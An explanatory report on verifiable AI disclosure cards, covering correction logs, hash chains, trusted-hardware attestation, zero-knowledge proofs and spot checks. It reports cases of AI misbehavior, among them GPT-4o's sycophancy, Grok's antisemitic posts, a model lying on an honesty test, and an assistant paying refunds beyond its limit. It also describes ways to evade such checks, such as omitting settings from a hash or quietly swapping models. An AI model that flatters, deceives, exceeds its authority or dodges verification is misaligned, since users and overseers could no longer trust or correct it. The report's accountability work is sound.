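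The choice of questions can also raise or lower a score. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says it designed one set of safety tests to be harder than its standard set and therefore expected lower scores. Ahmed and colleagues used the same method to test models from three developers. Anthropic's models scored about 82% on Anthropic's principles, OpenAI's scored 76% on OpenAI's, and Google's scored 64% on an older set of Google rules. But the rules and the graders differed, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that produced a mix of good and bad answers, so a customer can't use these percentages to predict how often a model will misbehave.

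Small differences may also be due to chance. Testers would need roughly 600 trials per model to reliably distinguish a true rate of 95% from one of 98%. Guo and Wolfe found a two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 596 prompts, which is small enough to be noise.

If an independent tester used the same questions and grader for every model, the percentages would be comparable, but only for the kind of pressure tested. Huang and Zhang compared how ten models ranked when a user stated the opposite opinion and when the user merely challenged the answer, and found the two rankings almost unrelated. An opposing opinion shifted GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 percentage points and Haiku 4.5's by 13, while a mild challenge shifted GPT-5 mini's by 5 and Haiku 4.5's by 22. A buyer choosing between these two models would need both results, and would need to know whether their customers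 tend to state opinions or ask "Are you sure?"

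## Keeping a record of corrections

A company that tests its system and listens to its customers will find faults, and the correction record is where the card lists them. A "correction" can be any of three things:

- A *system correction* changes how the system behaves. For example, the shop's assistant stops inventing a returns policy.
- A *document correction* changes what the card says about a system that stays the same. For example, the shop finds that it ran 200 test conversations where its card says 300.
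- A *commitment change* alters the promise itself. For example, the shop raises its refund limit from $500 to $1,000.

Suppose the assistant pays out $700 without an approval. The shop could repair the payment software, raise the limit to $1,000, or claim that the $500 limit was a typing error. The next card would be true in each case, and the entry "14 June: refund limit issue resolved" would fit all three. But a manager would still approve every refund above $500 only if the shop had repaired the software.

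Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, contained all three. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. Fixing this fault was a system correction. Anthropic also made a document correction by changing its February verdict on the risk from "very low" to "low".

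The commitment change concerned a threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give dangerous people significant help but don't meet the new threshold, so they might have met the old one. A reader who heard only that Anthropic had corrected its risk assessment could easily miss this.

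### What an entry needs

Here is a full entry for the returns policy fault on the invented card:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and type | 2026-04, system correction |
| Fault | The assistant invented a returns policy and described it to customers. |
| Found | 12 May 2026, by a customer who tried to return a kettle under the invented policy |
| Severity | Moderate: 41 customers read the invented policy, and 6 of them lost money until the shop repaid them. |
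| Cause | An update on 4 May removed the link to the returns page from the assistant's instructions. |
| Change | Version 3.2 quotes the policy from the shop's own returns page. |
| Retest | 300 questions about returns: 27 invented policies in version 3.1, none in version 3.2 |
| Versions affected | 3.1 only; version 3.0 passed the same test. |

The severity rating is the shop's own judgment, so the entry also gives the numbers behind it. A customer who thinks six people losing money is serious can then disagree with the rating.

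A clean retest means little unless the old version failed the same test. If version 3.1 had invented a policy only once in 300 questions on average, it would have had a 37% chance of answering all 300 without a failure, even with no repair. It failed 27 times, so the clean result is very unlikely to be luck. The evidence would be even stronger if the engineers hadn't seen the questions while making the repair.

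The retest also has to cover the version that customers use. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how authentic records can mislead. Someone approves a claim, an edit then changes its meaning, and the evidence and approval still refer to the earlier text. The shop would make this mistake if it retested a trial version, rewrote the assistant's instructions, and released the result as version 3.2. Including the hash of the tested files in the entry would expose the mismatch.

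Some fields differ for the other types. A document correction should give the old and new text, how long the error stood, and whether any conclusion changes. A commitment change should give the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and whether the current system, or one about to be released, would have broken the old commitment.

### An append-only log

The shop could still delete an embarrassing entry a year later and sign the shortened record. With an append-only log, the owner can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without being detected. The simplest version is a chain in which each entry's hash is computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash.

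The arithmetic is easy to follow if each entry is a two-digit number instead of text. To get the next hash in this toy example, multiply the previous hash by 10, add the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. For the entries 12, 30 and 45:

1. There is no previous hash yet, so the calculation starts from 0: 0 × 10 + 12 = 12, and the remainder is 12.
2. 12 × 10 + 30 = 150, and the remainder is 53.
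3. 53 × 10 + 45 = 575, and the remainder is 90.

Suppose the shop secretly changes the first entry from 12 to 13. That entry's hash becomes 13, which no longer matches the stored 12. The shop can hide the mismatch by recalculating the whole chain, which gives 13, 63 and 93. The altered log is then consistent, but it ends in 93, so anyone who wrote down 90 can tell the log has changed. With such a small hash, the shop could find a different edit that also ends in 90, but this isn't practical with SHA-256.

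The chain therefore protects the record only if outsiders keep copies of the latest hash. The shop could send a dated copy of the hash to an auditor and a trade body every month. These copies also expose backdating. If an entry dated March isn't covered by the hash the auditor received in April, the shop must have added it later.

Outsiders also have to compare their copies. Otherwise the shop could keep two logs, one with 12 faults for the auditor and one with nine for customers, and both would pass every check. Zhang (2026) applies append-only logs to the actions of AI agents in *Right to History* and acknowledges a related weakness in the system. Someone with full control of the computer could stop the logging software, edit the stored entries and rebuild the log. The system doesn't yet defend against this, but Zhang suggests sealed hardware and outside copies as remedies.

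Web security has used public logs of this kind for years. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to the bank's website. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked could issue a certificate for the bank's site to somebody else. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, certificates go into public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested. According to Zhang, the system now protects billions of certificates.

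Recalculating a chain that long would take too much work, so these logs use a *Merkle tree*. The tree combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels. Anyone who holds the final hash needs only 14 others, or 448 bytes in Zhang's system, to check that a given entry is in the log. A similarly short proof can show that today's log still begins with everything in yesterday's.

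An organization with a few dozen corrections could manage with the simple chain. It might not have to build its own log, since Tiltack and colleagues point to an existing standard, SCITT, for append-only logs of signed statements on any subject.

### Faults that never reach the log

Website owners want their certificates logged because major browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without proof of logging. Companies don't have this incentive to log faults, because a fault affects customers whether or not anyone logs it. The chain can show that nobody removed an entry, but not that the company entered every fault.

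Sometimes the company doesn't know about the fault. In Anthropic's case, the setting that turned off the biological weapons filters also turned off the record of flagged conversations, so nobody could find those conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic did so and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that there were now more likely to be similar problems it didn't know about.

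A company can at least make it easier for others to prove that it left out a fault it knew about. The shop could promise to log every reported fault within 14 days and give each person who reports one a signed receipt. Operators of certificate logs issue similar receipts, in which they promise to add a certificate within a set time. A customer with a 15-day-old receipt and no matching entry in the log could then prove that the shop broke its promise.

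### Four real cases

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin" but welcomed a second account on May 2, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

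That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), has most of what a correction entry needs. It gives dates and a provisional cause: several changes that had looked good separately, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also admits that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and that it launched the update anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

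The account doesn't include measurements of how sycophantic the model was before the update, during it or after the rollback. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy at the time. On a card, the value limit for sycophancy would have read "not tested", which might have made someone hesitate. The card would also have given the update its own version number and a description. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance or put enough detail in its release notes.

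xAI's chatbot Grok had two faults within about two months, which are easy to confuse. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and made the prompt public. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. An update to other code on July 7 had brought old instructions back into use, and it was live for 16 hours. Chan nevertheless attributes the July posts to an unauthorized change to the system prompt, which is closer to xAI's explanation for May. Numbered entries would make such mix-ups less likely.

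xAI's record of the July fault was a thread of posts, along with the new system prompt on GitHub. Elon Musk, who runs the company, had earlier said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations could be partly right, and a log would keep both with their dates. xAI also said that it had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", but outsiders can't tell from this whether the repair worked. A card entry would need a retest, for example by sending both versions the posts that had drawn antisemitic replies. It would also stand next to the May entry, so readers would see that publishing the prompt in May hadn't prevented the fault in July.

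In the third case, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it made the result sound further from 2 than it was.

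The speed of research bears on one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If a card had given the estimate and its range instead of "not yet by a factor of 2", readers could have seen how close the models were to the threshold.

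Because METR made this finding, a record that only Anthropic writes might never include it. A card would need room for disputed entries that show both the outsider's finding and the company's reply. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. A card can't resolve the conflict between disclosing that evidence and withholding it, but if Anthropic had put the hash of the private version on a card in August, anyone who later gained access to that version could check that nobody had changed it since.

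METR's review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, is a good model for recording corrections. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, so readers can see the error and its correction. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed, partly because of its own later tests, that the risk was very low. An entry that recorded only the miscount would leave readers unsure whether the conclusion still held.

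In the fourth case, a company changes a commitment, so there is no error to fix. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Anthropic among the eight companies, out of twelve, whose policies had conditions for halting development. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

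In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher collects the reasons people at Anthropic gave for changing its policy. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created strong pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, recorded the change on its public tracker, Watchtower.

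A card would have shown the old and new wording side by side, with the date and reason for the change, and stated whether any model in use or close to release would have triggered the old pause. These details matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report*, changes to a company's rules should meet a much higher bar, especially when a pending event prompts them. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never write strict ones.

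### Whether a long record is a good sign

An honest record can make a company look worse than its competitors. Suppose one company's assistant has 15 faults and the company lists 12 of them, while a competitor's assistant has 30 and the competitor lists 3. A customer who compares the two records sees fewer faults in the competitor's and chooses the worse assistant.

Fault reports from outsiders can help to correct this impression. Suppose independent testers find ten faults in each assistant. If eight of the ten are already on the first shop's list, that list seems to contain about 80% of all faults. Its 12 entries would then suggest a total of 15. If only one of the ten is on the rival's list, its three entries are about 10% of the total, which suggests 30 faults. In general:

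total faults ≈ (faults the company listed × faults outsiders found) / faults on both lists

Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious faults, which makes the estimate too low. The figure for the rival is little more than a rough guess, because only one fault was on both lists.

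Outside reports also reveal faults that a company might not find on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the same day.

Companies may also leave an event out because they don't accept that it was a fault. Gallagher gives an example from xAI, whose risk framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project listed the release as a broken commitment, which xAI probably would not have done.

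A tracker like Watchtower works best for changes to companies' public policies, some of which the law now requires them to publish. It couldn't have detected the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Reviewers with inside access, such as METR, can see more but may not be free to publish it. The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, so readers should check its verdicts against the original documents. Such checks would be easier if developers compiled their own violations in one place, as Chan proposes.

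Even a very candid company may withhold some of its most informative cases. Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's August report, with its many admissions, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic had asked its model Claude to check a draft against internal records, and it published Claude's criticisms. One was that the company had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract description. A correction record could also use such a description when the details have to stay secret.

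## Proving which model was tested without revealing it

The signature on the shop's card shows who approved the text, but not whether the assistant the shop tested is the one now answering customers. The shop could test a careful, expensive model and then switch to a cheap one without changing the card.

The switch can also happen without the shop's knowledge, because many companies rent their model from a developer or a hosting service. Tinfoil (2026), which sells such hosting and so has an interest in raising the problem, points out that a host might quietly serve a compressed copy of a model, or cut how much text it can process when traffic is heavy. Customers see only the replies, which are partly random, so a few strange ones are weak evidence of a change.

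If the developer published the weights, outsiders could compare the tested model with the live one, but the weights would no longer be secret. Sealed hardware, mathematical proofs and spot checks can all help link a test to a live system while keeping the weights secret. They differ in cost and in whom the reader has to trust.

### What has to match

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) uses the term "behavioral continuity" to mean that everything that shapes a system's behavior is the same in use as in the evaluation. The paper lists seven components. The right-hand column gives an invented example of how each could change at the shop.

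| Component | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Source code | The shop's program starts to drop the oldest messages in a conversation. |
| Model version | The developer puts a new model behind the old name. |
| Instructions | A manager adds a line about promoting kettles. |
| Retrieval (how the system looks up documents) | The assistant searches last year's defect list. |
| Tool definitions | The refund tool starts to accept gift cards. |
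| Runtime settings | An engineer raises the temperature. |
| Environment | The assistant moves from a test server to the live one. |

The hash of a model's weights can match even when filters around the model change its behavior. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a passage in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable. If a classifier detected that a customer was using the model to develop frontier language models, which violated the terms of service, the system would silently degrade the model's behavior without changing the hash.

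A live system is supposed to run on different servers from a test system, so a company can't require everything about the two to match. Azarang wants companies to declare in advance which parts must be identical, such as the instructions and safety filters, and which may differ, such as the name of the environment. Without such a list, a check would either flag every release or compare nothing.

The shop could print a hash of each part that must match. Readers would then see that the instructions changed between versions 3.1 and 3.2, without seeing the instructions. If a setting has only a hundred possible values, an outsider can hash all hundred and see which hash matches, so the shop should add a long random number to the setting before hashing it.

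Companies would mostly have to build this themselves. Azarang checked the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI models and agents, and found none that records a hash of the whole combination by default. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 assign fixed version numbers instead. In the case that prompted the survey, an automated pipeline approved a release based on 14 evidence records, all of which had an empty field for the system's identity.

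### How attestation works

An attestation is signed evidence that a computer ran a stated computation on stated inputs. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip, the chip derives a private key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

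Suppose the shop's developer won't reveal the model's weights, and an auditor won't reveal 200 test conversations. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Start.** The sealed environment starts up, and the processor records a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
2. **Check the software.** The developer and the auditor each send a random number and ask for a report. The chip signs a report containing that number, the recorded hashes and a fresh public key. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report. Both sides compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on.
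3. **Load.** If everything matches, the developer uses the fresh key to send the weights in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the conversations and the grading program in the same way. Only the sealed environment can decrypt them.
4. **Measure.** The software inside calculates a hash of each file it received.
5. **Run.** The model takes the test, and the grading program calculates a score.
6. **Sign.** The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes.
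7. **Verify.** Readers check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the model's hash with the one on the card.

The signed statement might read:

> Model 7c1e…, instructions 52d0…, grading program e94b… and conversations 0a3f… gave a score of 191 out of 200.

Readers learn the score but none of the contents. A regulator who later sees the conversations can check them against their hash.

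The check in the second step depends on the parties knowing what the software does. A matching hash shows that a particular program is running, but that program might copy the auditor's conversations and email them to the developer. Trask and colleagues therefore want all the software above the chip maker's code to come from public source code that anyone can rebuild. If someone compiles the source and gets the same hash, they know the running program was built from it.

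So far the statement covers only the test. It can cover the live service too only if the assistant that answers customers also runs in a sealed environment. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds this as the last stage of its protocol. The environment compares the hash of the model the developer has just loaded with the hash from the audit, and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the audit score, the question and the answer. A customer who receives a bad answer can take that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

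### Three prototypes

Duddu and colleagues describe LAMINATOR (2024) as the first framework for verifiable "ML property cards", their term for model cards, descriptions of datasets, and cards about single answers. It issues separate attestations for the make-up of the training data, the training itself, the test scores and each answer, which a reader can chain together. For example, a bank customer could learn, without seeing the model or the data, that a decision came from a model with a stated accuracy, which the bank had trained on data with a stated share of women.

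Duddu and colleagues assume that only the sealed part of the model provider's computer can be trusted. Readers also have to trust the chip maker's keys, and outside certifiers for facts that no calculation can establish, such as where a dataset came from. The prototype used SGX, an early sealed environment from Intel, and small models that classified census records, faces and film reviews. The largest had about 15 million weights, while even a small language model today has billions.

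Schnabl and colleagues tested a language model, Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights, in a sealed environment from Amazon's cloud service. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The hardware couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run such models, and this made the prototype very slow:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
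| Sealed environment, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Four processor cores without sealing | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without sealing | $0.12 | 202 |

The paper's summary puts the cost of the sealed set-up at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. But the 21.7 figure matches the gap between the unsealed processor and the GPU. By the prices in the paper's table, the sealed set-up costs nearly 50 times as much as the GPU. The team expects that a version with suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

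Even the slow version might be good enough for a test. The shop's 200 conversations have 60 turns each, 30 of which are replies. At 100 tokens a reply, that is 600,000 tokens, which would take one such machine nearly four days and cost about $35. Each reply would take almost a minute, which is far too slow for live customers.

Memory limits also forced the team to compress the model by storing each weight with less precision. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one on the GPU, which could also take in more text at once. Schnabl and colleagues compress the model inside the sealed environment, which signs the hashes of both versions so that an audit of the small version can stand in for an audit of the large one. The signature proves where the small version came from, but the gap in scores suggests that the two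 can behave differently, so a card should name the version that was tested.

Overhead is much lower on newer hardware. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines Intel's TDX, which seals a whole virtual machine, with NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that can produce its own attestations. It reports less than 11% overhead for common operations on large language models. Its stated aim was low overhead compared with the same work in a sealed environment, so the figure probably excludes the overhead of the sealing itself.

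PAL\*M also handles datasets too large for sealed memory. The Pile, a training set, is more than 800 GB, so the software has to read records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order, and the machine's operator could swap some of them. To detect this, PAL\*M hashes each record as the software reads it and combines the hashes into a value that would change if a record were swapped. The order of the records doesn't affect this value, just as the order of 12, 30 and 45 doesn't affect their sum.

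Each of these teams built its own procedure. *Cove* offers reusable building blocks instead, so a new combination of developer, auditor and test doesn't need a new protocol. Its open-source version also runs on Intel TDX.

### What the hardware can't guarantee

All three prototypes require readers to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon for Schnabl and colleagues and is Intel and NVIDIA for PAL\*M. Anyone who obtains a vendor's certifying key could produce valid attestations for computations that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors. Readers could then rely on whichever vendor they trust, but the secrets would be only as safe as the weakest system.

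Schnabl and colleagues also exclude attacks that merely block the service. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude these too, along with physical attacks, such as tapping the wires to the memory or swapping the GPU, and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that documented attacks on such hardware weaken the guarantee, especially against someone with physical access to the machine.

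The developer behind a disclosure card often owns the machine or rents it from a close partner, so physical access is a realistic concern. But an ordinary company that wants to hide a model swap would probably leave something out of the measurement, which is easier than tapping memory wires. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's sealed AI service that found many weaknesses of this kind, such as settings that affected the service but were missing from its hash. If the shop's hash covers the instructions but not a setting that switches off the defect list, the attestation stays valid while the assistant gets worse.

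An attestation also describes only one sealed environment. The operator can run a second environment with another model on the same machine and send some customers there. Customers are protected only if their own software checks the attestation each time it connects, as browsers check a website's certificate. Trask and colleagues hope these checks will eventually need as little attention as a browser's lock icon.

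### The double-blind test of Gemini

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in a sealed environment.

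Outside testers normally have to send their questions to the developer's service, where the questions could end up in training data, even by accident, or the developer can give the testers its weights and risk a leak. The pilot was coordinated with PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

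AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore institute used its own private questions about harmful content in the local context.

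Google also wanted to keep the code that runs the model secret, but an auditor who can't read the code can't rule out that it sends the questions somewhere. The published method lets the developer black out parts of its code, as long as these parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the sealed environment. This lets the auditor rule out a leak without knowing what the hidden code does.

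Google didn't fully meet this standard in the pilot. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, report that rewriting the Gemini software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. As a result, some of the code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the operating system from its source, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

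Trask and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against the user. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, the same company from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. There is no sign that Google looked at them, and looking would have been much harder than with an ordinary test. But a skeptical reader still has to trust Google more than the word "double-blind" suggests.

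The pilot showed that two organizations would entrust real secrets to such a system. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material: the 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The technical report on the new pilot gives no scores, so readers can't tell from it how safely Gemini behaves. A disclosure card would also need a check that Google serves the same weights to its customers, but the procedure ends when the sealed environment shuts down and includes no such check.

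The extra computation was apparently not the main obstacle. The report puts the overhead below 5%, though this figure comes from NVIDIA and was not measured in the pilot. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. Larger models will be harder to handle, since Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organization FAR.AI of a meeting on AI verification, describes current sealed hardware as generally impractical for running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes.

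The parties can also choose who receives the result. If only the developer receives it, the developer could hide a bad score, unless it had promised in advance to publish the result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For a disclosure card, the statement might be that the model with hash 7c1e… scored 191 out of 200. Readers could check the proof themselves, so they wouldn't have to trust a chip maker.

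A toy model illustrates how someone can check a calculation on hidden weights. It has two secret weights, 3 and 4. It multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 4, then adds the results. For the inputs 2 and 1, the output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10.

Before the test, the company commits to its weights. It raises 5 to the power of each weight, divides by 23 and publishes the remainders:

- 5³ = 125, and the remainder is 10.
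- 5⁴ = 625, and the remainder is 4.

The company then claims that the output for the inputs 2 and 1 is 10. To check this, a customer raises each published number to the power of the matching input and multiplies the results: 10² × 4¹ = 400, which leaves a remainder of 9. The customer also raises 5 to the power of the claimed output: 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, which leaves a remainder of 9. The remainders match, so the claim is correct. If the company had claimed an output of 11, the second remainder would have been 22, and the customer would have noticed the mismatch.

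The check works because 5 to the power of (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) equals (5³)² × (5⁴)¹, and the customer can calculate the second expression without knowing the weights. With numbers this small, anyone could find the weights by trying every possibility, so real systems use far larger numbers. The output does reveal that twice the first weight plus the second equals 10, but any published output would reveal something similar.

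Real proofs are much more complicated. The toy model only multiplies and adds, but language models also use functions for which this shortcut doesn't work, and they perform billions of operations for every token. A proof system has to translate every operation into a form it can check. In 2024, Duddu and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing sealed hardware. They cited a system that took 72 seconds to run one pass through the training data of a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, and prove that the training was done correctly.

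Generating proofs has become faster since then but remains slow. FAR.AI's summary from May 2026 describes proofs as historically "many orders of magnitude slower" than running the model itself. It reports that several research groups have narrowed the gap over the past two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible in the coming years. In June 2026, Gloria Z still put the slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

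Suppose the slowdown is a factor of 1,000. A reply that takes two seconds would then take more than half an hour to prove, which is too slow for live customer service. The shop's 200 long conversations contain 6,000 replies, so proving them all would take one machine about 139 days, or a hundred machines about a day and a half. A company needs to prove a test result only once for each version, so zero-knowledge proofs could become practical for test results on a card well before they are practical for everyday answers.

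### Spot checks on live answers

Checking some of the answers afterwards takes less computation. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can run a customer's question again and compare the results. But the same model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has tampered with it. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, which can make the model produce a different word.

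*DiFR* is a method for telling such noise apart from a real change. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. An honest provider's answers should then differ very little from the trusted copy's, so an answer that differs a lot is suspicious. The method is designed for open-weight models. If the weights are secret, the trusted copy would have to stay with the developer or in a sealed environment.

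*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a way for the customer to check whether the provider ran the named model. The customer's software inserts a few extra tokens at random places in the question and already has the results that the named model should calculate for them. A privacy technique keeps the provider from seeing where these tokens are. If the provider runs another model, the results for these tokens should differ from the expected ones.

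Some companies already verify their own live systems. Tinfoil says its Modelwrap tool cryptographically guarantees which weights it is serving. In spring 2026, Anthropic listed "provable inference" among its most ambitious security projects, with a target date in September. Provable inference means signing a model's outputs so that others can trace them to specific weights.

In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on the systems that serve customers and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began to sign all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, and the signing has already caught one harmless fault. The company now prefers the term "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to reach the same assurance.

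The prototype mainly helps Anthropic detect tampering by intruders or by its own staff. The update doesn't announce any way for customers to run the check. A hospital that uses Claude would still have to trust Anthropic's claim about which weights produced an answer, although Anthropic would now have better evidence for that claim.

### Audrey Tang's three steps

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, combines several of these ideas in *Safety cases we can check together*. The proposal grew out of work with SpaceXAI on publishing the engine that recommends posts to its users. Tang notes that "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow than it is today. The proposal has three steps, each of which addresses a different part of this problem.

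Developers could **publish an identity hash** in the name of every deployed version of a model, and run the model so that it always gives the same answer to the same question. The hash would be easy to add, but outsiders can't recalculate it without the weights, so a dishonest developer could print one model's hash and run another. The repeatable answers are more useful. A customer could save a hundred questions and answers in June and send the same questions in July. If any answer differed while the hash stayed the same, something must have changed. The hash would have to cover the whole deployed system, because otherwise a new system prompt could change the answers and make it look as if the developer had swapped the model. Developers might resist because forcing identical answers can slow a service down.

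A developer could run the tests for its system card inside a sealed, trusted execution environment and keep complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and the attestation. The prototypes and the Gemini pilot suggest this is already feasible for small models. It would stop a developer from testing one model and reporting the score under another's name, or editing the transcripts later. It wouldn't show that the system is safe, and it would prevent selective reporting only if the environment also added every run to an append-only log before anyone saw the score.

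The developer could deposit an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow and commit in advance to when it will become public, for example once openly available models are at least as capable in every risk area the developer tracks. After release, anyone could recalculate the hash and repeat the tests. Tang suggests that until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the deposited model produced particular outputs.

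Escrow would provide the strongest evidence of the three, because readers would eventually not have to trust the developer or a chip maker. A developer who knows that everyone will be able to check its claims in three years also has a good reason to be honest now. But by the time the model is public, the shop may have replaced it twice, and the evidence will come too late to be much help to a customer who lost money. The deposited copy would also be an attractive target for thieves before the release.

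Developers would probably resist this step most. An old model can reveal how its maker builds new ones, and the condition "at least as capable on every risk" lets developers argue that the release isn't due yet. A fixed date on the card would be easier to enforce, and a named outsider could delay the release if the model still seemed dangerous. The escrow holder could also compare the file's hash with the published one on the day of deposit, which would catch a wrong file years before the release.

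## What a valid card leaves unproved

Suppose the shop's card has a valid signature, describes the assistant now answering customers, and is true in every line. The assistant could still work against those customers. It might have a trait the card doesn't mention, or misbehave under a condition no test included. It might keep a promise that was bad to begin with, or depend on a safeguard that runs every time but often fails.

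### Traits the card doesn't mention

If a kettle manufacturer paid the shop, the shop could train its assistant to recommend that manufacturer's products whenever a customer seemed unsure. This would not make any entry on the card false, because no entry covers recommendations.

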